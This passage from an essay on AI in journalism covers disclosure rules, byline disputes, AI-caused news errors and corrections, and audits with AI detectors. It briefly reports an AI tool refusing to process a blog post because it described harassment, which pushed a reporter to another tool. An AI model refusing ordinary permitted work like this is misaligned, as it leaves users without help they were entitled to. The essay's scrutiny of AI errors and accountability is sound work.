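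A site can also claim that editors review everything, but a reader can check whether they have enough time to do so. If the site publishes 200 articles a day and names one editor, that editor has less than two and a half minutes for each, even working eight hours without a break. That doesn't prove that any particular article went unread, but it is a good reason to ask the site how its review works. If the site names nobody as responsible, it probably can't rely on the exemption, even if its editors review every article.

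The newsletter is the hardest case to decide. The guidelines don't require the reviewer to be a different person from the one who prompted the model, and an individual can hold editorial responsibility. In the Commission's example, a self-published AI book on climate change needs a label because no competent person reviewed it, which suggests that a competent author's own review could be enough. If the planner read only for tone, or wrote about epidemiology instead of housing, she would need a label. If she wrote for free as a hobby, she might fall outside the Act.

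Her self-review is still weaker than a newspaper's editorial review. She chose the documents and wrote the prompt, so she will probably miss any misunderstanding of her own that shaped the draft, and nobody else reads it before her subscribers do. She may also not qualify for the easier route for recognised media providers, which depends on belonging to a system of editorial standards. The Journalism Funders Forum expects that smaller outlets will have to put their editorial policies in writing, and a single page would probably be enough for her.

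She has less reason than a newspaper to use the exemption. Subscribers pay for her judgement about housing, and she could describe how she applies it quite accurately by saying at the top of each issue that a model drafts it from council papers and she checks the draft. Disclosing this would also protect her from being exposed later.

### When an assistant restates the news

Many people now get a newspaper's reporting from a chatbot that has reworded it. If a resident asks an assistant why her bus no longer runs, it may summarize the newspaper's report and credit the paper. Article 50(4) doesn't cover that answer, because the European Commission doesn't regard a news summary as published when only the user who asked for it can see it. The company behind the assistant must make sure users know they are dealing with AI and must mark the output for detection software, but nobody has to review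 what the answer says about the council.

These answers have often misused the names of news organisations. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. For the report, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news, in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with serious faults such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers. Major inaccuracies appeared in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

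The companies have released much stronger models since then, so those percentages are probably too high for today's assistants. The study also tested news questions chosen by broadcasters with an interest in the result, though that doesn't explain why one assistant did so much worse than the others. A lower error rate wouldn't solve the problem of responsibility. A service that answers ten million news questions a day and misattributes 1% of them would still attribute false statements to real news organisations 100,000 times a day.

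An outlet's name in such an answer works somewhat like a byline, but without even the approval that makes ghostwriting tolerable. Henry Miller approved Monsanto's draft, whereas the newspaper has never seen the assistant's three sentences and can't withdraw them. If the newspaper corrects its own article the next morning, the resident who asked on Monday evening will still have the old version, and neither the newspaper nor, in practice, the AI company will tell her about the correction.

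A publisher that runs its own chatbot, as USA Today Co. does, can at least answer for it. When another company's assistant uses a newspaper's name, it implies an accountability that the newspaper can't provide. The assistant could avoid most of the harm by attributing to an outlet only exact quotations and claims linked to the relevant article, and by presenting everything else as its own summary. A reader who wants to rely on the answer should open the link, because that page has the byline, the date and any correction.

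### Norms that work without a newsroom

An honest writer can follow some byline norms without an editor. She can sign with her real name, or with a pseudonym that carries no false credentials. She knows better than any editor how she made a piece, so she can disclose that in a sentence. She can link to her documents, give an address for complaints, and put a dated correction at the top of the page when she makes an error. If the first version went out by email, she can also include the correction in the next issue.

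Other norms fail when a writer works alone. A house byline such as "Housing Desk" is misleading if the desk is one person using ChatGPT, and "Reviewed by our editors" is false for the same reason. A promise to investigate complaints means less when the writer would be investigating herself. She can reduce that problem by joining a press council that accepts individuals, or by agreeing with another newsletter writer to read each other's disputed pieces.

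An automated site can name both its software and a human owner in the byline, with a telephone number that somebody answers. If the owner won't do that, readers have neither editorial review nor an accountable person to rely on, and they should treat the site's articles as unverified tips, useful at most for finding an original document.

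## Accepting, refusing and answering for a byline

In September 2026 Cleveland.com published a story under the name of Kaitlin Durbin, a government reporter at its sister newspaper, the Plain Dealer. Durbin was on her honeymoon and said she hadn't written or reviewed any of it. The site removed her name, said it had added the byline in error, and credited the story to its Express Desk, the house byline it uses for work produced with AI tools. Tobitt (2026) includes the case in *AI in journalism*, a running list of mistakes and scandals she keeps for Press Gazette.

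Durbin is a real reporter who works for the company, so no identity check would have shown that the byline was false. It was false because she hadn't agreed to it. A reader who called her about an error would have reached someone who knew nothing about the story. A reporter can fairly answer for an article only if she has seen it and had a chance to keep her name off it.

### Byline strikes

In a byline strike, reporters keep working but together refuse to let the newspaper print their names. All 150 members of the union at the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette once did this after a 10% pay cut and 12 years without a raise, according to CBS News' *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette Reporters, Editor Stage Byline Strike*. The tactic is mild because the newspaper still gets its stories and the reporters still get paid.

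Reporters at the Toledo Blade, unlike those in Pittsburgh, objected to how their own articles were handled. In January 2021 they withheld their bylines to protest edits to stories about the attack on the US Capitol, Poynter reported. The newspaper's owner disputed the union's accusations. A reporter whose story has gone through a rewriting tool is in much the same position as the Toledo reporters, because she may no longer be willing to defend the published words. Readers can't tell from a missing byline whether reporters object to the article itself or to something else, so the reporters have to explain their protest elsewhere.

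### Asking before using a reporter's name

McClatchy, which owns the Miami Herald, the Sacramento Bee and other local papers, uses a tool built on Anthropic's Claude to rewrite its reporters' stories for different lengths and audiences. Kristine Sherred of the Tacoma News Tribune came across one of these rewrites by chance, a few weeks after a colleague wrote about a man who takes his golden retriever out in a motorcycle sidecar. The new version was choppier and lacked the colleague's byline. Phillips, in *WHAT WE'RE READING*, quotes her account from the Northwest Labor Press.

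Elsewhere McClatchy kept reporters' names on the rewritten stories. CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026) reports that Kathy Vetter, the company's chief of staff for local news, said McClatchy would use a reporter's byline on AI-generated versions wherever a union contract didn't forbid it. Reporters who attended a training session quoted her as saying that "to let AI have credit hurts my heart".

Vetter has a point, because the reporter did the work that makes the story worth reading, and the Tacoma reporter got no credit for his. But a byline also tells readers that the person named wrote the article or at least approved it. In a New York Times report excerpted by longform.social, Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter at the Sacramento Bee, said that signing a story she hadn't written "feels like a lie". She has interviewed many relatives of people killed in traffic crashes. She told CJR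 that she assures them they can trust her, but also has to explain that her employer might feed their story to a chatbot and turn it into five key takeaways. Even a contributor line naming her would associate her with something she finds revolting. The company could settle most of this dispute by asking each reporter before it publishes a new version.

Some unions want contracts to let journalists remove their bylines from stories that involved AI. Staff at EdSource, a nonprofit that covers education in California, demanded this right for stories that involved AI without their consent. The union at The New York Times proposed a similar right when AI was used without the reporter's knowledge. Times management rejected or altered most of the union's AI proposals in April 2026, according to a member of the union's bargaining committee.

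If a clause requires only a reporter's knowledge, an editor could tell her that software was about to rewrite her story and then print her name over her objection, whereas a clause requiring her consent would let her refuse. Either clause is nearly useless unless the newspaper has to notify her before publication, since Sherred and her colleagues learned about the sidecar story only because she happened to see it.

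Managers argue that AI is changing too fast to make promises about it in a multiyear contract. Tyson Evans, the chief product and brand officer at ProPublica, told CJR that it is "just too soon to know exactly where these tools will end up". ProPublica's staff had held a one-day strike in April, partly over AI. Evans's argument is reasonable against a contract that lists permitted tools, since the list would soon be out of date. It is much weaker against a clause on bylines, because a newspaper can ask a reporter for permission to use her name whatever the software can do by then.

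Unions that make arguments about integrity are also protecting jobs, but a reporter who is worried about her job can still be right that her byline would mislead people. The Seattle Times agreed in contract talks that AI would not interview sources or write stories. Its staff still picketed the building on 30 September 2026 because the company hadn't offered the same protection to others, such as copy editors and photographers (Kaste, 2026, *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI*). After layoffs at McClatchy, Lange said in CJR's *McClatchy’s post-layoff future* that AI was "clearly part of the plan moving forward".

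Most American journalists have no such contract. CJR cites a 2022 Pew survey in which about one in six journalists employed at US news outlets belonged to a union, and another 41% said they would join one if they could. Even union members may not feel free to refuse. Reporters at the Idaho Statesman worried that if they kept their names off AI versions, they would fall behind in page views, which their managers track. An editor who wants real consent should either count the traffic from AI versions towards the reporter's total whether or not the reporter's name appears, or not count it at all.

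### The Akron protest against DeeperDive

On 28 October 2026, unionised journalists at the Akron Beacon Journal and the Record-Courier, two newspapers in north-east Ohio, began withholding their bylines from stories featuring DeeperDive, a chatbot on the newspapers' websites that generates summaries of their coverage. The action was to last 14 days, a period that included the November general election. The NewsGuild's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* (2026) announced it on behalf of the union.

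USA Today Co., formerly Gannett, owns both newspapers, but the chatbot comes from Taboola, an advertising company with about nine thousand publishing partners, according to CJR's *Locally Sourced Chum* (2025).

The Ohio reporters objected to having their names on the same page as summaries they hadn't written and couldn't correct. Unlike in the McClatchy dispute, nobody had rewritten their articles. Tawney Beans, who chairs the union's Akron unit, said they had "the right to withhold our bylines for reasons of journalistic integrity".

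The union says that in October, DeeperDive replaced a murder suspect's name with the name of the reporter covering the case. Presumably the software confused two names on the same page and took the reporter's from the byline. The union says its members have caught DeeperDive inventing facts in many other cases across the company's newspapers, but its announcement describes only this one.

It also accuses USA Today Co. of breaking its own rule that a "human in the loop" must review computer-generated content before publication. It's hard to see how a person could review a chatbot's answers to readers before they appear. Either the company thinks the rule doesn't cover DeeperDive, or it is ignoring the rule, and its reporters deserve to know which. The union wants the company to pause the chatbot and follow its existing policy. The company doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the byline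 protest. Staff had also coordinated a lunch-break protest under the slogan "No Slop in Our Shops", according to The NewsGuild's *Unionized USA Today Co. workers protest company’s irresponsible use of AI*.

The Akron protest deprives readers of accurate information, because the withheld bylines correctly named the people who reported and wrote the stories, and it leaves the chatbot running. During an election, it would have made it harder for voters to find out who had covered a local race or to tell the reporter about a mistake. The reporters probably had few other ways to put pressure on a large company, but an explanation beside each unsigned story would have made the protest clearer and reduced the harm.

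### The Politico arbitration

Journalists at Politico got two AI products withdrawn, though it took well over a year. Their first union contract, ratified in 2024, required the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect people's duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering also had to meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

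One of the products, Live Summaries, put AI-generated coverage of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate on Politico's homepage. The other, Report-Builder, produced 500-word policy reports for subscribers, with headlines and citations to the journalists' signed articles. The union filed its first grievances in August 2024. *Politico/E&E News reporters go to arbitration over AI* (Roush, 2025) dates the arbitration hearing to 11 July 2025.

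That November, the arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract with both products. According to The NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), he found that nobody had edited the summaries and that Politico had left their factual errors uncorrected. The reports had no editorial review and contained "glaring errors". He concluded that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". After months of talks over a remedy, Politico agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to The NewsGuild's *VICTORY*.

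These accounts come from the winning side. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) also attributes the findings to the union. The ruling enforced one company's contract and doesn't bind other publishers, but it shows how a general ethical principle can become enforceable. The Society of Professional Journalists can only ask members to be accountable, whereas Politico had signed a contract promising human oversight, so an arbitrator could check whether it had complied.

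A right to withhold bylines would have achieved much less at Politico, because Politico wasn't asking reporters to sign the summaries or reports. Report-Builder still benefited from reporters' names by citing their work in text the reporters hadn't checked. If unions negotiate only over bylines, managers may therefore publish the AI's work without one.

### What readers lose when a name disappears

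When reporters refuse their bylines, newspapers usually substitute a house byline or an editor's name. McClatchy's papers have used several credit lines for AI versions of their stories, and the choice depends partly on whether the newsroom has a union.

| Credit line | Newspaper | What readers learn | What they can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reporting by" a named reporter, "Produced with AI assistance" | Centre Daily Times, which has no union | Who gathered the facts | Whether the reporter approved this version |
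| "Edited by" a named editor, "story produced with AI assistance" | Sacramento Bee | Which person handled this version | Who gathered the facts |
| "The Sacramento Bee staff, summary produced with AI assistance" | Sacramento Bee | Which newspaper is responsible | Who gathered the facts and who checked the summary |

A reader who sees only "staff" can't look up the reporter's earlier work or judge how well she knows the subject. Lange has covered traffic deaths since 2024, which is useful to know when reading about a dangerous road. A bereaved relative who finds a mistake may remember Lange's name from the interview, but another reader with information about the same crash won't know which reporter to contact.

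Readers lose some accountability when a reporter's byline is left off an AI adaptation of her story, but the newspaper still has to answer for the article. An editor who approved the AI version is a better contact than a reporter who never agreed to it. Ideally, the newspaper would name that editor, disclose that AI adapted the story, and link to the original, where the reporter's byline is accurate. Readers could then find out who did the reporting without her having to sign the adaptation.

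### Jayson Blair and the older way of answering for errors

Consent determines who is answerable for a story. The case of Jayson Blair, the New York Times reporter who invented and plagiarised material, shows what being answerable used to involve. In April 2003 the San Antonio Express-News complained that his story about the mother of a missing soldier closely resembled one by its own reporter, Macarena Hernandez. Blair couldn't convince his editors that he had gone to Texas, and he resigned on 1 May.

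The Times had a team of journalists compare Blair's stories with phone records and expense claims and call people he had written about. On 11 May the paper published their account of more than 7,000 words, which identified problems in at least 36 of the 73 articles he had written since the previous October. The search was much easier because the team could tell from Blair's byline which articles to check and whose expenses to examine.

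The byline was less useful for prompting complaints. The family of Jessica Lynch, a soldier rescued in Iraq, noticed that Blair had described nonexistent tobacco fields near their home. They joked about it but never called the newspaper.

Blair's managers were also held responsible, and the Times investigated the editors who had trusted him as well as Blair himself. A year earlier the metropolitan editor, Jonathan Landman, had emailed colleagues that they had to stop Blair from writing for the Times, yet other editors later gave him major national stories. Howell Raines, the executive editor, and Gerald Boyd, the managing editor, resigned on 5 June. The paper then created the post of public editor to examine readers' complaints. Many staff were already angry about how Raines ran the newsroom, so the case doesn't show that one dishonest reporter is enough to force an editor out.

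### Who was held responsible for AI errors

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer published a summer reading list that recommended books that don't exist. Marco Buscaglia, a freelancer, had used an AI agent to create the list for King Features, a Hearst company that sells ready-made content to newspapers. King Features supplied it to both papers as part of a supplement. The Sun-Times inserted the supplement without having its own editors review it, and didn't tell readers that another company had produced it.

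King Features ended its relationship with Buscaglia, saying he had used AI without disclosing it, against company policy. Buscaglia accepted the blame and told The New York Times he felt bad that the Sun-Times and King Features were "taking the shrapnel for it". The Sun-Times removed the section from its electronic edition and changed its policy to require licensed content to meet the paper's own editorial standards and identify the supplier.

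The chief executive of Chicago Public Media, which owns the Sun-Times, published a long account of what happened, and the Inquirer's editor called it "a serious breach". Media Nation's *AI roundup*, which covers both responses, argues that executives at the papers could not have known that the supplement contained AI material. Even if so, an editor who looked up a few of the titles would have found the problem, and the same check would have caught a careless or dishonest human writer. Buscaglia made the original mistake, King Features sold the supplement, and two newspapers published it, but only Buscaglia is known to have lost work over it.

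Tobitt's list includes three later cases in which the writer worked directly for the publication, so there was no supplier to share the blame.

| | New York Times book review, January 2026 | Ars Technica article, February 2026 | Berlingske article, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tool did | Put material from a Guardian review into a draft | Gave the reporter paraphrases that he mistook for quotations | Invented material because it hadn't received the article it was supposed to summarise |
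| What the writer did | Alex Preston, a freelancer, didn't notice the borrowed language | Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, didn't check the quotations against the source | A journalist at the Danish newspaper used the tool's output against its rules |
| What the publication did | Published the review; a reader noticed the similarities | Published the article despite a ban on unlabelled AI material | Published the article despite a ban on AI for direct article production |
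| Correction | An editor's note at the top of the review | A retraction, with apologies to readers and the person misquoted | Removal of seven paragraphs and correction of two quotations |
| Sanction | The Times stopped working with Preston | Ars Technica fired Edwards | Berlingske suspended the journalist |

The error at Ars Technica began when Edwards, who was unwell, wanted exact quotations from a blog post by Scott Shambaugh, a software engineer. He tried an experimental tool based on Claude Code, which refused to process the post because it described harassment. He then pasted the post into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words in his notes. He used the paraphrased words as quotations in the article without going back to the blog.

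In each of these cases the writer received the heaviest known penalty. That is mostly fair, because the writers used the tools themselves and didn't check the results. But penalties for similar failures vary. When the Times corrected the false Poilievre quotation, it blamed its reporter but announced no penalty. Two months earlier, it had dropped Preston, a freelancer. Plagiarism is arguably worse than a careless misquotation, which may justify the difference, but freelancers are also much easier to drop.

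As far as is known, none of these publications investigated its own editors as thoroughly as the Times investigated Blair's. Doing so over a single article would have been excessive. The Times and Ars Technica did check the writers' other work and found no further problems. Ars Technica also changed its rules to bar reporters from using AI to extract or summarise material that they then attribute to a named source. That change will probably prevent more errors than firing Edwards will.

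Editors can accept blame too. In April 2026 the Mississippi Free Press found that it had published an AI-written column by a contributor using a false identity. Payment details exposed the contributor, as they had Margaux Blanchard at Wired. Kevin Edwards, who edits the opinion section, told readers that "the mistake was mine".

### Why a machine can't answer for a story

Peter Vandermeersch, a former chief executive of the newspaper publisher Mediahuis Ireland, used ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini to summarise reports for his blog about journalism. The summaries contained invented quotations, which he published. A reporter for NRC, a Dutch newspaper Vandermeersch had once edited, could not verify quotations in 15 of 53 posts. Emily Bell, one of the people misquoted, described the affair in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), where she argues that there is "little accountability in blaming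 a chatbot".

Vandermeersch could be questioned. He admitted that he had trusted the summaries and, more seriously, that he had discovered false quotations in two articles late in 2025 but hadn't corrected them. Only he could have made that second admission. Mediahuis suspended him from a fellowship. None of this has an equivalent for the chatbots, so the norm that the named person must answer for the work applies to AI-drafted articles only if that person is human.

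A language model can't give binding consent to a byline. It can refuse a request, but that doesn't make it responsible for the article. When Edwards's first tool refused, he tried another.

A model also can't reliably explain what it did. If an editor asks it why it changed a quotation, it will probably produce a plausible reason, but that reason is new text and may not describe what happened. A saved copy of the prompt, source material and output is better evidence. Berlingske could explain its invented quotations because somebody established that the tool had never received the earlier article. Blair's editors, by contrast, could ask him to describe the house he claimed to have visited and judge his answers.

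Punishing a tool also fails, because switching it off may prevent further errors but won't make other tools more careful. When Politico shut down Report-Builder, the managers who had wanted the product felt the loss. Such penalties are useful because they give managers a reason to test the next tool properly before using it.

### Taking the blame for management's choice

A reporter might object that these norms make her take the blame for a system she didn't choose. Something like this happened at the Sacramento Bee in April 2026, when McClatchy's AI tool rewrote a story about sexual assault allegations against a congressman and confused the experiences of different women in one sentence. Company policy required the original reporters to review the AI version, and they missed the mistake, according to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026).

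The newspaper removed the line without publishing a correction, apparently against McClatchy's own policy. Greg Farmer, the company's executive vice president of local news, said "our journalists reviewed this article before publication and confirmed it was factual". He said an editor had changed it because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. Readers of his reply would conclude that the reporters had approved any error.

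The company was right to want the original reporters to check the text, because they knew the facts best. But they were looking for errors they would never have made themselves, in an article they hadn't asked for. Bee reporters withhold their bylines from these versions, which keeps readers from thinking the reporters wrote them, but the reporters still have to check them and can be blamed for an article without getting credit for it.

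The objection doesn't excuse a reporter who chooses a tool herself. Benj Edwards, for example, could have copied the quotations directly from Shambaugh's blog. It also doesn't excuse a reporter who signed an AI draft without reading it when she had a fair chance to check it. If Ruth Keller approves the model's draft of her bus-route story and it contains a wrong vote count, she should answer for the error even if her newspaper bought the software, because she attended the meeting and had her notes.

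A reporter has a much stronger excuse for missing an AI tool's errors if she couldn't refuse the tool or didn't have enough time to check its work. Suppose her editor tells her to check six AI versions of a story in the last twenty minutes of her shift. She should still report any error she notices, but the person who set that schedule is mainly responsible for the ones she misses. If the newspaper publishes a version without showing it to her, she isn't responsible for its errors at all.

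The same reasoning applies to the editor whose name replaces hers. "Edited by Tom Brandt" gives readers someone who can correct the article, but Brandt may have had no more say than Keller in buying the software. If the tool makes the same kind of mistake in dozens of stories, the executive who chose it and kept it running should explain why, just as the editors who kept promoting Blair had to. A newsroom can make this easier by publishing the name of the manager responsible for each AI tool. It should also let reporters refuse a byline without penalty and record how much time they had for checking.

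### What a correction should say about AI

A correction should first tell readers what was wrong and give the right information. If AI introduced the error, the correction should also explain how, because readers may want to check other things the tool produced. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) clearly described "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool" and attributed to someone who hadn't said them. The Times's correction about Poilievre was similarly specific, though it appeared more than two weeks after the article.

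Some publications disclose much less. The Dutch edition of Harper's Bazaar published a list of the best Dutch books of 2024, and Thomas Heerma van Voss, whose book was on the list, noticed that it misdescribed the plot. The magazine corrected and republished the list without answering his questions about AI. It did not admit that AI had written the article until NOS, a Dutch news organisation, asked.

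A newspaper's explanation of an error can also be wrong. In May 2025 the Danish newspaper Politiken published an AI-generated fact box with false claims about an author's books and prizes. It told readers that the errors had occurred while it was testing tools based on its own archive. But its editor-in-chief, Amalie Kestler, told the trade publication Journalisten that staff had instead used an open AI tool for the fact box and that nobody had checked the result. An editor who doesn't yet know the cause should correct the facts at once, say that she is still investigating, and update the note later.

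The correction shouldn't mention AI if AI had nothing to do with the error. If Keller misheard the vote count and typed the wrong number into her notes, a correction that blamed the model for repeating it would be misleading. But if the newspaper had hidden that AI drafted the story, it should disclose that separately.

Suppose ChatGPT, when asked to shorten the bus story, stated two riders' worry as fact, and neither Keller nor Brandt noticed. The correction might read, "An earlier version of this article said the cut will leave older residents unable to reach the clinic. Two riders said it could. ChatGPT changed the sentence while shortening the article, and our reporter and editor missed the change. We have checked the rest of the article against the reporter's notes and found no other errors."

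This wording mentions the software's part in the error without treating it as an excuse. It doesn't need to name Keller and Brandt, because the original disclosure already did. If the newspaper required them to use the tool, the correction should say that too, so readers don't assume it was their idea. The correction's last sentence is true only if somebody has done the checking.

An AI tool that has made one error may have made others. After someone found mistakes in one of CNET's AI-drafted explainers, the site audited all 77 and issued corrections on 41. An editor in that position should publish a list of the affected articles as well as a note on each. She should also correct every version of a story that the newspaper controls, including summaries, translations and newsletters, because someone who read only a summary won't see a correction at the bottom of the original.

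## Auditing whether AI use is disclosed

CNET could recheck its AI-drafted explainers because it knew which articles they were. Outsiders who want to know how often newspapers disclose AI use don't know which articles contain AI text, so they have to find it first, usually with a detector, and then look for a disclosure. The main audits of newspapers since 2025 all used the same commercial detector, Pangram, so their results depend heavily on how often Pangram is wrong.

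### A survey of 1,528 newspapers

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) is the largest audit. It covers 186,507 articles collected from the websites of 1,528 American newspapers between 15 June and 15 September 2025. The AI detector Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, so about 9% showed some sign of AI.

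The researchers classed an article as "mixed" if the detector, Pangram, found both human and AI passages in it, or if Pangram labeled it only "possibly AI" or "likely AI". Some of the mixed articles may therefore be uncertain cases rather than joint work by a person and a model.

Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles at newspapers with a print circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. A minority of small papers accounts for much of that gap. The median small paper had 2.9% of its articles flagged, and the median large paper 1.8%. The comparison included only 24 large papers. Weather stories had the highest rate by topic, at about 28%, followed by science and technology (16%) and health (12%). Stories about war, crime and religion were all between 4% and 6%.

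The rate of AI use also varied by owner. It was above 15% at the chains Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media and below 1% at Hearst. By Pangram's count, Advance, which owns Cleveland.com, used AI for 81% of its weather reports. Advance discloses AI use in its weather coverage.

The rate was 31% for articles in other languages, mostly Spanish, and 8% for those in English. Machine translation does not seem to explain the difference, because when Russell and colleagues used a language model to translate 300 English articles into 12 languages, the translations generally got lower AI scores than the originals. The 31% still needs caution because, according to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), the documentation for a later version of Pangram lists AI translations as outside what the tool is meant to judge.

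To check disclosure, the researchers read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed AI use. Allowing for the margin of error, the true share of flagged articles with a disclosure is between about 2% and 7%. The abstract of the July 2026 conference version by Russell and colleagues still gives an earlier count of five disclosures in 100 articles, but the larger check is the one to cite. Because each newspaper contributed one article, a newspaper that labels hundreds of AI weather reports counts no more than one that labelled a single story.

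Few of the 193 articles without a disclosure broke a public promise by their newspaper. Of the 200 newspapers, 12 had a published policy allowing some AI use and two had one prohibiting it. The researchers could find no policy at the other 186. An article might also be labeled mixed because of light AI editing, which most newsroom rules wouldn't require a reporter to mention. The check therefore shows that readers were rarely told about AI use, but it can't establish how often reporters broke a rule.

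The researchers also fact-checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human-written. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 41 of the AI-labelled articles and 5 of the human-labelled ones. One newspaper's article about its own history said it printed five days a week, but it prints only two. In another, most of the quotations from a county meeting were not in the transcript. Newspapers that rely on AI may also have fewer people to check facts, so the software probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Even so, 41% is too high to assume that editors are catching the errors.

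A smaller part of the study followed ten reporters, nearly all of them veterans, chosen because Pangram had flagged several of their recent articles. Pangram flagged essentially nothing they published before ChatGPT and 40% of what they published in 2025. None disclosed AI use. The researchers emailed those with a public address, and nobody replied.

Pangram Labs, the detector's maker, is one of the four institutions behind the paper, and two of the paper's authors, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, wrote the technical report on the detector. The company benefits if people believe that AI text is common and that Pangram finds it reliably. The researchers checked Pangram's labels against those of a competitor, GPTZero. Of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human-written, GPTZero gave 490 the same label. Of 500 that Pangram had labelled AI-generated, GPTZero classified 108 as human-written. The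 comparison can't show whether GPTZero missed all 108 or Pangram mislabelled some of them.

### Opinion pages and politicians

Russell and colleagues also tested 44,803 opinion pieces from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. The share with signs of AI use rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. In the summer of 2025, Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of news articles in the same three papers. It labeled most of the flagged opinion pieces as a mix of human and AI writing. Most of the flagged pieces were by guest writers, especially politicians, executives and scientists, while the rate for veteran columnists was below 0.5%.

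In August 2026, after the Druckenmiller op-ed, Albergotti tested 310 guest columns that the same three papers had published over the previous month. Pangram flagged 50 of them, or 16%. It labelled 10 as AI, meaning it attributed at least 80% of the text to AI, and 40 as partly AI. The increase since 2025 may be smaller than it looks, because the earlier figure included staff columnists, who rarely seem to use AI. The Times and the Post, which both forbid contributors to draft with AI, published 29 of the 50 flagged columns.

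Politicians' op-eds had the highest rate, with Pangram finding AI text in 28 of 54. New York Focus, a state politics site, tested the pieces for *New York politicians are using AI to write their op-eds* (2026). All were by elected officials and had been published since 1 May in City & State, the Albany Times Union and the New York Daily News. None of the 54 had a disclosure, although state legislators had passed their bill on labelling AI news content in June.

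When the reporters then asked the officials, nine acknowledged that they or a co-author had used AI, in 10 of the 28 flagged articles. Five couldn't be sure because so many people had worked on the piece, four denied it, and nine didn't respond. The admissions make this audit more informative than its size suggests, since the evidence for those 10 articles no longer depends on the detector.

### What a detector can't show

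A detector looks for patterns that are common in AI text and rare in human writing. Pangram divides an article into segments, scores each one, and combines the scores into a label for the whole article. Pangram works only from the finished text, so it can't show who used AI, whose argument the article makes, or whether anyone checked the result.

State senator Kristen Gonzalez signed an op-ed in which Pangram flagged one paragraph. Her spokesperson told New York Focus that her office hadn't used AI but one of several outside contributors had. In a news story, the AI text may come from someone the reporter quoted. Russell and colleagues found 1,376 articles with at least one long quotation that Pangram classified as AI, and in most of them it classified the rest of the article as human-written. Presumably many of those quotations came from press releases. A published op-ed also contains editors'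 changes. Jonathan Alpert, the psychotherapist who denies using AI for his New York Times essay, told Harrison Dupré it had gone through several rounds of revision with the paper's staff.

A human-written label doesn't show whose views a piece expresses. A detector would have correctly labelled Monsanto's draft for Henry Miller as human-written. Frank Morano, a New York City councilman, used ChatGPT for an op-ed about legalising bodega cats and told New York Focus that the positions were entirely his, which no detector could confirm or refute. Detectors also can't distinguish an AI draft that a reporter has checked line by line against her notes from one that nobody has read.

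*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* points out that a detector score of 70% does not establish that AI wrote 70% of the text. In Albergotti's test, Pangram scored Santiago Schnell's Washington Post essay at 100%, though Schnell described only light use of ChatGPT. He may have understated what the software did. But if his account is right, an auditor who treats every flag as a sign of AI drafting will wrongly count some writers who only used AI to polish their own text.

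### How often detectors flag human writing

Text published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is the best material for measuring false positives, because almost none of it can be AI-generated. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, used human writing from before 2020, including 300 news articles. They also tested a free detector, which misclassified 78% of the news articles, so an auditor shouldn't assume that one tool's results apply to another. In 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested 495 passages by well-known bloggers, short-story writers and scientists. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used 200 texts from a standard benchmark.

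Two larger tests followed in October 2026. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram on 20,100 web pages from a control period, when any flag was probably an error. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) used 5,000 abstracts published between 2009 and 2018. The table also includes the newspaper survey's op-eds from before December 2022, though Pangram staff helped run that test.

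| Test | Human-written texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 300 news articles | 0.08% | 1% | 0.26% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 texts of several kinds | None | None | Not tested |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages | None | None | 19 (4%) |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 20,100 web pages | 2 (0.01%) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 scientific abstracts | 1 (0.02%) | Not tested | Not tested |
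| Russell and colleagues | 5,029 op-eds | 5 (0.10%) | Not tested | Not tested |

These are good results, especially for Pangram, but the small tests can't establish a very low rate. If the actual false positive rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no wrong flags in *n* texts is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Finding no wrong flags in 200 texts is therefore compatible with a rate as high as 1.5%, and finding none in 495 is compatible with a rate of about 0.6%. The 0.08% rate for news is less precise than it looks, because it appears to come from a single wrong verdict across four rounds of testing on the same 300 articles, with thresholds that Jabarian and Imas had set to suit each detector on those texts.

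Detectors also miss some AI text, and the share they miss depends on the model that wrote it. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 model versions rewrite scientific abstracts and found that Pangram missed between 6.5% and 79.8% of the rewrites, depending on the version. Newspaper articles may be easier to judge than abstracts, but an audit that flags 9% of articles has probably undercounted. Comparing years is also risky. If the flagged share fell from 9% to 6%, reporters might be using AI less, or they might have switched to a model whose text the detector misses more often.

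### From a survey to one writer

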